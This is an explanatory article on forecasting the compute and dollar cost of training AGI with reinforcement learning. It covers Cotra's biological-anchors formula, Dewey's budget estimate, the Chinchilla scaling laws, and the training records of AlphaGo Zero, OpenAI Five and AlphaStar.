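# Estimating the compute and cost of training AGI with deep reinforcement learning

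## What does the cost of training AGI mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Since the late 1980s, forecasters have tried to estimate when it will arrive from the amount of computation it should take. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that early estimates, by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among others, compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain. That comparison covers the computation needed to run a finished mind but leaves out what is needed to produce one. Newer estimates concern training, the computation that turns a neural network with random settings into a useful one. The best documented is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of AI.

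In this literature, "cost" sometimes means the number of computations and sometimes money, and AGI has several definitions. The figures make little sense until both terms are defined.

### Learning by trial and error

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that series, and training adjusts them automatically. In deep reinforcement learning (RL), the network takes actions, and the training program adjusts its parameters to favour actions that earn more reward.

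Take a small network that steers a figure through a simulated maze. The maze program is the environment. At each step the network receives the figure's position and returns a probability for each of four moves, and the computer draws one of the moves at random according to those probabilities. The attempt, or episode, ends when the figure reaches the exit or has used up 20 moves. The reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. Suppose that recent episodes earned 0.2 on average, and that in this one the figure got out in 14 moves. The training program then shifts every parameter a little in whichever direction makes those 14 moves more probable, in proportion to the surplus of 0.8. After a failure the surplus is −0.2, and the shift is weaker and runs the other way. With θ for the parameters, R for the reward and b for the recent average, the change is

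Δθ ∝ (R − b) × Σ ∇ log p(move | position), summed over the moves of the episode.

Practical systems add many refinements to this rule. In its basic form, it reinforces all 14 moves equally, though some were probably detours. These mistakes average out only over many episodes, which adds to the cost of training.

Pretraining uses existing data. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the training program corrects it immediately because the text contains the answer. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a single token can provide up to about 16 bits of correction, compared with at most one bit per episode in the maze.

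Developers often pretrain a model before training it with RL. To automate customer service calls, for example, Cotra suggests that a developer might pretrain a model on internet text, train it further on transcripts of real calls, and then improve it with RL, using a second model's predictions of how people would rate each call as the reward.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A FLOP count is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. The totals are so large that forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10^24.

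A simple rule links the size of a model to the compute for training it. Let N be the number of parameters. To produce one output, a plain network uses each parameter about once, multiplying an incoming value by it and adding the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so one forward pass costs about 2N FLOP. To learn from the output, the training program must also work backwards through the network and find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about 4N FLOP, because, as *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) explains, the program computes two things at every layer: how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it passes further back, and how it depends on the layer's parameters, which it uses to change them. Forward and backward together come to 6N. For D tokens or other data points,

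training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* estimates training compute at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP.

The rule closely matches a more detailed count. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, adds up the operations in each layer of the first transformer, the 2017 network from which today's language models descend. The total is 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The rule gives 6.8 × 10^18, which is six times the product of the network's parameters (about 150 million) and the tokens it trained on (7.5 billion). The parameter count excludes the embedding tables, which only look up a list of numbers for each word and require almost no computation.

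Some designs depart from it. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so N should include only the parameters in use. Image networks use each parameter many times per pass, and Cotra allows for 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter. Epoch AI's *Backward-forward FLOP ratio* finds that with small batches, the backward pass can take three times as much compute as the forward pass, instead of twice as much. Long inputs also add compute, because a transformer compares each token with the earlier ones. In a model as wide as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, this extra compute equals the basic 2N once the text reaches roughly 150,000 tokens. These corrections are small for forecasts that range over many orders of magnitude.

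RL needs an addition to the rule because the network has to produce its own training data. Each move in the maze takes a forward pass before the network can learn from it. If the training program learns once from every move, each move takes 2N FLOP for acting and 6N for learning, or 8N in total. For a network of 10,000 parameters and a million moves, that is 8 × 10^10 FLOP. If the program discards nine moves in ten, say because most attempts were uninformative, it uses 20N FLOP for acting and 6N for learning per move it learns from, so acting takes most of the compute. Running the environment takes additional compute.

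Acting also uses chips less efficiently than learning does. In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process all its tokens at once. A model that writes its own text must finish each token before starting the next. Liu (2023) calculates in *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* that a trillion-parameter model would need at least 1.3 seconds per token to read its parameters from the memory of one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the time. Running many episodes in parallel recovers most of the lost throughput but doesn't make any single episode finish sooner.

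### Operations, rent, hardware and programme

The cost of training can mean at least four quantities, which differ widely for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The narrowest is the compute used in the final training run, rumoured to be 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Forecasters like this quantity because it does not change when chips get cheaper, but it depends on counting conventions. Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, though chips perform 8-bit operations much faster. It also records further training of a pretrained model in a separate column, so the headline figure may leave out a later stage of RL.

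The rental price of a training run is what its chip time would cost on the market. Liu estimates $37 million for GPT-4, assuming that an A100 rents for $2 an hour and every chip works at its top speed. Chips in large runs spend much of their time waiting for data, so at a more realistic 30% of top speed the price exceeds $100 million.

A developer that buys its chips has to pay for them in advance. By Liu's figures, finishing the same run in 90 days would take about 29,000 A100s, which would cost about $430 million at $15,000 each, excluding networking and buildings. This overstates the cost of training the one model, because the developer still has the chips afterwards.

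In its widest sense, the cost of training AGI covers the whole research programme, including staff, experiments, failed runs, data and environments. Meta trained a language model of 175 billion parameters in 2021 and published its engineers' logs. The work took three months and about 90 restarts, where an uninterrupted run would have taken 33 days. Liu expects such problems to at least triple the cost of a large model. These wider costs could matter even more for AGI. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his lay summary of Cotra's work, Karnofsky points out that someone must also find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task, and that this may turn out to be prohibitively difficult. Giving a network a million tries at running a research laboratory would be much harder than giving it a million tries at a maze.

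When an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, he said it had cost more. His answer fits three of the four meanings of "cost". So the choice of meaning alone can change a dollar figure by a factor of ten, which matters a great deal to an investor but is small compared with the uncertainty about the compute itself.

### Rough sums, and what they bound

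All these forecasts are Fermi estimates, made by splitting a question whose answer nobody can look up into parts, guessing each part and multiplying the guesses. In a quick estimate for AGI, Liu reasons that the brain has about 10^15 synapses and that a synapse seems to store no more than one parameter can, so a network might need 10^15 parameters to match the brain.

Multiplying rough guesses works better than it looks because independent errors partly cancel. If each of four guesses is typically off by a factor of ten, in either direction, their product is typically off by a factor of a hundred rather than ten thousand. The errors don't cancel this way if the guesses share a mistaken premise, such as that the brain is a sensible basis for comparison.

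Even for models that exist, the inputs to a cost estimate are often guesses. Epoch AI gives its best compute figures a margin of error of a factor of 3 in either direction and its most speculative ones a factor of 31, and it classes its GPT-4 figure as speculative. The uncertainty is far larger for a system that nobody has built. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that her estimate of the training compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

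The estimates mostly support only the claim that a given amount of compute would be enough to train AGI, not that this much is needed. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, if experts had had two to five years to experiment with it. His median guess for that amount is 10^36 FLOP, and better algorithms can only lower the figure. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report, treats the training of one giant model as a soft upper bound, because a method that needs less compute may be found first. Epoch AI interprets its own later forecast the same way in *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, and adds that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high if current kinds of language model remain dominant.

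Karnofsky reports that training a model larger than the brain on tasks that take days or months of thought would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the prices of the time, far more than all the world's wealth. This figure has some use as an upper bound on what a crude method would cost, to be set against falling prices and improving algorithms, but none as a prediction of what someone will pay. Karnofsky defends the approach on those terms in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

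The upper bound on compute holds only if everything else needed to train AGI is available. Davidson's model has no term for data or environments, and Cotra told Filan that a shortage of either could delay AGI even after the compute had become affordable. An estimate of sufficient compute can therefore be too high, because someone finds a method that needs less, and still lead to a date that is too early. There is no comparable lower bound, because showing that a given amount of compute is necessary would require ruling out every method that uses less, including those nobody has thought of.

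### What the money is supposed to buy

Cotra's target is transformative AI, which is not quite the same as AGI. Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It later complained that most readers underestimated the change it had in mind, which was a larger change in human welfare than the Black Death or the two world wars had made. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be. Cotra defined the change by economic growth. Transformative AI makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles in about two and a half years instead of 25. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives the same threshold as growth of 20 to 30% a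 year.

Training compute can only be estimated for a model, so Cotra estimates it for a "transformative model", a single network that would produce this growth rate if many copies of it were deployed. Such a model could be superhuman at some tasks and lack ability in others. She pictures something close to a virtual worker that does what a person could do remotely, about as well and as cheaply, which she regards as sufficient for this growth rate but not strictly necessary.

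Davidson's AGI must be able to do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and do them "readily", meaning that organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year. Many narrow systems that together cover these tasks would also count, and the definition does not require a boom to follow. Karnofsky's version of transformative AI covers only the activities that advance science and technology.

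The cost of training AGI can depend heavily on whether AGI must be able to do all of the economy's work or only a large part of it. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) as training AI to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. He considers anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible.

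The published figures hardly reflect differences in how AGI is defined. *Grokking bioanchors* suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same biological starting points under a somewhat different definition, and Davidson reused her distribution of training requirements for his own, differently defined target. An estimate based on the human brain gives a figure for something roughly as capable as a person, and is too coarse to distinguish a model that could automate science from one that could automate everything.

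## How is a training-cost estimate built?

Forecasters start these estimates from either a required model size or a budget. Cotra guesses how large a model would have to be to transform the economy, works out how much computation its training would take, and converts the total into dollars. Daniel Dewey, whose 2021 estimate draws heavily on hers, starts from a budget and works out how large a model one could train with it. Both methods need a rule for how much data to use when training a model of a given size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that the usual rule was wrong.

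### From a required model to a price

Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation that the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of model activity that corresponds to one second of human experience. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. In an example of Cotra's that Epoch AI repeats, a model runs on a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain but also processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, so its F is the same as a person's. The unit is convenient because developers can run a model at many speeds without changing the total.

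H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one useful data point. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea to Cotra, who defined it as how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts text gets this feedback as soon as it sees the next word. If the only feedback is the result of an hour-long game, H could be as long as an hour.

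Training takes K × P^α data points, where P is the number of parameters and α controls how fast the need for data grows with the model. When α = 1, K is the number of data points per parameter. Doubling the number of parameters then doubles the data needed, but at α = 0.8 it multiplies the data needed by only 1.74.

Multiplying FLOP per subjective second by subjective seconds per data point and by the number of data points gives FLOP, so the units are consistent. The formula has the same structure as the rule 6 × N × D, with F × H in place of 6N as the computation per data point. As printed, it has no separate term for the backward pass, which would triple the total. That factor of three is small relative to the forecast's uncertainty, but it matters when comparing the result with the published compute of a real model.

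A larger model increases training compute in two ways, because it takes more compute to run and needs more data. Cotra assumes that P is about a thirtieth of F, so at α = 0.8, doubling the model's size doubles the compute needed to run it and multiplies the data needed by 1.74. Training compute therefore rises by a factor of about 3.5.

The last step is to divide the total number of operations by the number a dollar buys, which gives the price. Only this step changes when chips get cheaper. Cotra uses 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2020, which she calls optimistic even for a well-optimised run in that year.

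### A model that learns video games

Cotra's own worked example is a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, a much smaller goal than AGI. Such a model would need meta-learning, which means that training would have to produce a network that can itself learn new skills. Cotra wanted to explain why nobody had yet demonstrated one. One explanation was that training it would have cost too much.

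People take hours to play a new game well, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She supposed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with F = 10^11 and at least 3 × 10^9 parameters. For the data she took K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. Her calculation appears as

3,600 × 10^11 × (1,700 × (10^11)^0.8) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which at 10^17 FLOP per dollar comes to $200 million.

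The two sides of the printed equation are not equal. (10^11)^0.8 is about 6.3 × 10^8, which makes the product 4 × 10^26 FLOP and the price $4 billion. The printed line has F raised to the power 0.8 where it should have P. With P = 3 × 10^9, P^0.8 is 3.8 × 10^7, which gives 6.5 × 10^10 data points and a total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. So the stated answer follows from her assumptions, and only the printed working is wrong.

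An error like this is easy to miss because few readers know whether 10^25 or 10^26 is more reasonable. The error is visible in the units, since the bracket should contain a parameter count and 10^11 is a rate of computation. Her other figures also support 3 × 10^9 as the correct value. Her brain-sized model has F = 10^16 and P = 3 × 10^14, a ratio of about 33, which is also the ratio of 10^11 to 3 × 10^9.

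Later in the same chapter, Cotra prices a variant with only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and one hour-long data point per parameter. Training it would take 10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP and cost $2.7 million, though she prints $2.25 million, a harmless error. F and H are the same in both versions, so the nearly 90-fold difference in price comes entirely from the number of data points.

### A brain-sized model

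For a transformative model, Cotra's central values are F = 10^16 and P = 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Of her three brain-sized scenarios, the one that needs the least compute has quick feedback, with a median H of 32 subjective seconds. The calculation below uses that H and the same K and α as the video-game example.

- Data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14
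- FLOP per data point: 10^16 × 32 = 3.2 × 10^17
- Total: about 2 × 10^32 FLOP

Cotra reports a median of about 10^31 for this scenario, a twentieth of the hand calculation's result. Some of the gap looks like rounding. Her other two scenarios have median horizons a thousand and a million times longer and otherwise use the same inputs, so the three medians should lie a thousandfold apart. Her report gives 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38, while Epoch AI's guide to it gives 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37. Both sets fit medians near 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37, with the outer two rounded in opposite directions. The hand calculation would then be too high by a factor of about seven.

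The rest probably comes from K and α, which are probability distributions in the full model. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous commentator on language models, describes Cotra's assumptions about data as broad, with substantial weight on data growing in proportion to model size or faster. One reconstruction of the model gives α a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. It sets the level of the curve at a trillion parameters, where the median requirement is 10^11.2, or about 160 billion data points. K = 1,700 implies 6.8 trillion at that size, about 40 times as many. Using the reconstruction's central values for the brain-sized case gives about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, so Cotra's median lies between the two results. On this evidence, 1,700 is towards the high end of what she thought likely, and using that value from the video-game example will give too high an estimate.

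K and α also can't vary independently. If K stays at 1,700 while α rises from 0.8 to 1, the brain-sized model needs nearly 800 times as much data. Adjusting K to keep the data requirement for a trillion-parameter model fixed means that the same rise in α only triples the brain-sized model's requirement. The second approach makes more sense, because the curve should pass near models that people have trained. For a network the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 give 1.7 trillion data points, compared with the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used.

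At 2020 prices, 10^31 FLOP would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced that year, and 2 × 10^32 FLOP would have cost twenty times as much.

### From a budget to a model

Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) starts from what someone might plausibly spend. The largest training runs of the time cost a few million dollars, which is little by the standards of big science. Dewey's lower budget is $1 billion, about what it costs to run the Large Hadron Collider for a year. His upper budget, $100 billion, is based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Each cost about 1% of American GDP a year for a few years, equivalent to roughly $60 billion and $140 billion a year, respectively, in the 2020 economy.

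He then needs a price. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and between 1970 and 2010 that number had grown tenfold every five to ten years. For the following 20 to 50 years he allows anything from 10^19 to 10^23. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives

$10^9 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar = 10^28 FLOP,
$10^11 × 10^23 FLOP per dollar = 10^34 FLOP.

Four of the six orders of magnitude between these totals come from the price of computing and only two from the budget.

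To find how large a model that compute could train, Dewey uses an equation from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N and D are the numbers of parameters and data points, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. The first term in the bracket shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less data.

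Dewey finds the best compromise by imagining a model x times smaller that trains on x times more data, at the same cost. He differentiates the loss with respect to x and looks for the N and D at which no such exchange would help. Writing r for α_N/α_D, he gets

D = (D_c / r) × (N / N_c)^r.

Data should therefore grow as N^r, so r corresponds to α in Cotra's formula. Compute grows as N^(1+r), and the best model size grows as compute to the power 1/(1+r). Dewey lets r range from 0.5 to 1 and varies the constants to cover tasks other than text. A large D_c represents a task with rare or poor feedback, on which the same budget trains a smaller model. D_c therefore accounts for much of what Cotra represents with H.

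To check the equation, he enters GPT-3's training compute of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and reports a prediction of 127 billion parameters, compared with the actual 175 billion. The test is weak because, as he notes, OpenAI had used the same research to choose GPT-3's size.

The remaining step is to estimate how large the model must be. Dewey assumes that the brain performs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second and that a model performs about 10 FLOP per parameter in one forward pass. A model would then need 10^12 to 10^16 parameters to do a second's worth of the brain's work in a single pass. He also assumes that the brain is as good at every task as a network of that size could become with unlimited training. A developer would instead give a somewhat larger model less training, which reaches the same loss with less compute. By the equation, this model should be (1 + r)^(1/r) times as large, which is 2.25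 times at r = 0.5 and 2 times at r = 1. This brings the range to about 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 parameters.

Dewey means this as an upper bound, since most tasks probably use a small part of the brain. The bound covers only what a person can do in a second or less. He bets that longer reasoning consists of many such steps, which a model could chain together by working on its own earlier results.

Dewey concludes that budgets on this scale may well buy enough compute for models as capable as people at everything except the tasks that are hardest to train for. Some overlap was hard to avoid, because his estimates span a factor of a million in compute and ten thousand in the size of the target. His claim is modest, since he was looking for a reason to think human-level models clearly out of reach and found none in budgets, chip prices, scaling laws or neuroscience. The data requirement came closest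 to being such a reason. Runs of this size would need between 10^13 and 10^22 data points, at least 30 times as many as GPT-3 had, and people could label or judge only a tiny fraction of them. Dewey expects simulation and self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, to supply much of the rest.

### What changed in 2022

Dewey later added a note to his page, warning that his analysis does not account for models like Chinchilla and that he has not checked how they would change his numbers.

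Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on model size. With ten times as much compute, the model should grow 5.5-fold and the data only 1.8-fold. Most developers of large models trained on about 300 billion tokens and kept adding parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times as much compute, both should grow about 3.2-fold.

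DeepMind tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

One of the team's three methods was to fit the loss with a simpler equation than Kaplan's,

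L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b,

where E is the error that even a perfect model would make. On a fixed budget, the best N grows as compute to the power b/(a + b). If a and b are about equal, as the experiments suggest, that power is one half and the ratio of data to parameters stays nearly constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that exponents of 0.35, with B about 2.85 times A, give the familiar rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

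Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier result partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and should fall towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length, so their results from partway through a run looked worse than those of a shorter run with its own schedule would have. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) trace much of the discrepancy to Kaplan's team leaving the embedding tables out of the parameter count while working with small models, in which those tables make up a large share of the total. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under the same conditions, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

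The table below shows the effect on Dewey's estimate for a task that resembles predicting text. The 2020 figures extend his GPT-3 check with r = 0.75, the middle of his range, and the 2022 figures are based on an assumed 20 tokens per parameter.

| Training compute | Parameters, 2020 law | Data points, 2020 law | Parameters, 2022 law | Data points, 2022 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 5 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^14 |
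| 10^34 FLOP | 1 × 10^17 | 1 × 10^16 | 9 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^17 |

Under the 2022 law, the same money trains a model 5 to 14 times smaller than under the 2020 law. With the largest budget, the 2020 law gave a model well above the highest brain-sized bound of 2 × 10^16 parameters, while the 2022 law gives one half that bound. The smaller model performs better than the larger one would have, which undermines the use of parameter counts to compare models with brains. The last row extrapolates ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest run in the study. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their data at high compute, which suggests that the best models there may be smaller still.

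Hoffmann and colleagues found a more efficient way to train models, but their figures raise Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to train AGI. By those figures, a trillion-parameter model should train on 21.2 trillion tokens, which means roughly K = 21 and α = 1 in her formula. The brain-sized model then needs 6.4 × 10^15 data points and 2 × 10^33 FLOP, ten times the earlier hand calculation.

nostalgebraist traced this odd result to the structure of the model. Cotra takes P from the brain, so a finding that large models need more data can only raise her total, even if smaller models have become better in the meantime. Gopher shows the problem on a scale that people have tested. Suppose a forecaster had decided that some task required 280 billion parameters. By the new rule, such a model should train on 5.9 trillion tokens, at 17 times Gopher's actual compute. Yet Chinchilla outperformed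 Gopher with no extra compute at all.

A forecaster could avoid this by fixing a level of performance instead of a size, but nobody knows what loss corresponds to AGI, whereas neuroscientists can at least estimate the number of synapses. The brain's balance of size and data may also not suit a machine. A comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* points out that more data is very hard for an animal to get, because it would have to live longer to collect it. Evolution may therefore have favoured larger brains and less experience than a developer would choose. If so, a smaller network with more training might do the same work, and a brain-sized P overstates the requirement.

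The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the cost of training alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now train small models on far more data than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. A developer who expected to run millions of copies of an AGI would have good reason to spend more on training than the rule implies to get a smaller model.

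### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Both estimates apply rules from text prediction to a system that would learn at least partly by trial and error. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) checked whether RL follows similar rules, with Cotra's framework explicitly in mind.

The researchers first had to choose what to measure, because the score in a game may not improve smoothly with compute as loss in text prediction does. In the shooting game StarPilot, a network that aims and dodges well enough to score 5 or 10 points needs little more skill to score 15 or 20. The researchers therefore rated each network by the least compute needed to reach its score with a model of any size. Measured this way, performance followed an equation much like Kaplan's, with moves in the game in place of tokens. They trained networks on three simple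 video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and recognising handwritten digits with a reward for each correct answer.

The best model size grew as compute to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the task. For text, Kaplan found a power of 0.73 and Hoffmann found 0.5, so RL does not look very different in this respect. In Cotra's formula, however, a power of 0.4 means α = 1.5 and a power of 0.8 means α = 0.25. For a model 100,000 times larger than any in the experiments, the data requirements implied by those two values of α differ by a factor of nearly two million. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their exponents literally, because they did not tune a separate run for each compute budget, and they leave open the possibility that careful measurement would give 0.5 for every task.

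The tasks differed far more in the level of the curve, which K and H represent in the formula. Digit recognition with immediate feedback and Dota 2 had similar exponents, but a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to use compute most efficiently. Hilton and colleagues do not think the flaws in their measurements can explain a gap that large. They suspect much of it comes from the longer delay between action and reward in Dota 2.

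## How much experience did earlier reinforcement learning systems need?

When Cotra and Dewey made their estimates, the largest RL runs on record had all trained networks to play games. Between 2017 and 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go and AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II, while OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. All three matched or came close to the best human players, but only after far more practice than a person could get in a lifetime.

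### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version played 29 million games in 40 days. At an hour per game, a person playing nonstop would need about 3,300 years to play that many.

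Almost all the compute went into choosing moves. Before each move, the program looked ahead with 1,600 simulations, each of which ran a new position through the network. At about 150 moves per game, 4.9 million games took roughly 1.2 × 10^12 forward passes. The network learned from only 1.4 × 10^9 positions, each of which took about as much compute as three forward passes. Choosing moves took about 270 times as much compute as learning from them, whereas in the simple maze, choosing moves took a third as much compute as learning. The search gave the network better games to learn from, so the number of games alone understates how much compute the training took.

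The most detailed cost estimate comes from Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Impacts. Carey used two methods to estimate a cost of about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. The first started from a statement by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that the hardware cost up to $35 million, though other projects used it too. The second started from the cost of renting the chips at Google's public price, which was $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that, which gave about $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million for the whole project.

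Carey gives the compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, so the total is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the run would have cost $1.6 million, less than a twentieth of the public rental price.

### OpenAI Five

By the time OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, it had played about 45,000 years of games against itself, according to OpenAI (2019). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, quoted in *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*, supposed that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours of play to become a professional. That is about two years of nonstop play, so by his figures the program had 20,000 to 33,000 times as much practice.

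The amount of experience depends on whether each hero is counted separately. A Dota 2 team has five heroes, and a separate copy of the network controlled each one. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) noted that an early version played 180 years of games per day, or 900 counting each hero separately. The 45,000 years seem to be a total for games, not heroes. The network had 159 million parameters and acted 7.5 times per second of play, so the rule 6 × N × D gives 10^22 FLOP for one copy and 5 × 10^22 for five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports a measured 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is much closer to the estimate for five copies.

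Cotra's report puts OpenAI Five's experience at about 7,000 subjective years. A later run may explain why this figure is so low. During the original ten months, OpenAI repeatedly changed the network, and the game's publisher changed the rules. OpenAI then trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute and won over 98% of its games against the original. If experience shrank in proportion to compute, Rerun played for about 8,000 years. Rerun is the better guide to how much training it takes to learn Dota 2 with a known method. The original run is closer to what it takes to do so for the first time, though it too leaves out many failed experiments.

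Both compute figures cover only the learning step, which accounted for about 30% of spending. Running the network to choose actions took another 30%, running the game took 30%, and the rest was overhead. Choosing actions should need only a third as much compute as learning from them, based on the operation counts, but it cost as much because it uses chips less efficiently. At Cotra's price, the learning step would cost about $700,000 and the whole run a little over $2 million.

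OpenAI also used extra experience to save time. In small trials, learning from eight times as much play at each update brought the network to a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast, but used roughly three times as much experience in total. OpenAI could not save experience by reusing it. Learning from the same play two or three times halved the speed of training, and when the network learned from it eight times, it sometimes failed to learn the game at all.

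### AlphaStar

AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players, and that RL then raised it above 99.8%. In a smaller set-up without human games, the network had a rating of 149 after 10 billion steps, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. With full use of the human data, the same amount of training gave a rating of 1,540. Counting only AlphaStar's own games therefore leaves out a great deal of experience that people supplied.

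DeepMind trained 12 agents to play StarCraft against one another, each on 32 of Google's AI processors for 44 days. This comes to about 405,000 processor-hours, which The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) priced at over $3 million. Cotra's report puts the training at about 10^23 FLOP and 400,000 subjective years of experience. If those years cover all 12 agents, each had about 33,000 years of practice.

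| System | Training compute | Cost | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | about $10 million, with earlier experiments (Carey) | 29 million games in the longer run |
| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP for learning alone | about $2 million at Cotra's 2020 price | 45,000 years of games |
| AlphaStar | about 10^23 FLOP (Cotra) | over $3 million at cloud prices (The Register) | 400,000 subjective years (Cotra) |

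### Eighteen years of brain activity

OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. Carey asked when this trend would pass the amount needed to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of childhood. An AI with that much compute should learn about as much as an 18-year-old if its learning algorithm, built-in knowledge and data were as good as a person's.

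AI Impacts collected estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain, with a median of 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, simulating a brain for 18 years, or 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, would take 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 3,500 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. The lowest estimate gives a total of 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than AlphaGo Zero used, and the highest gives 5.7 × 10^33 FLOP.

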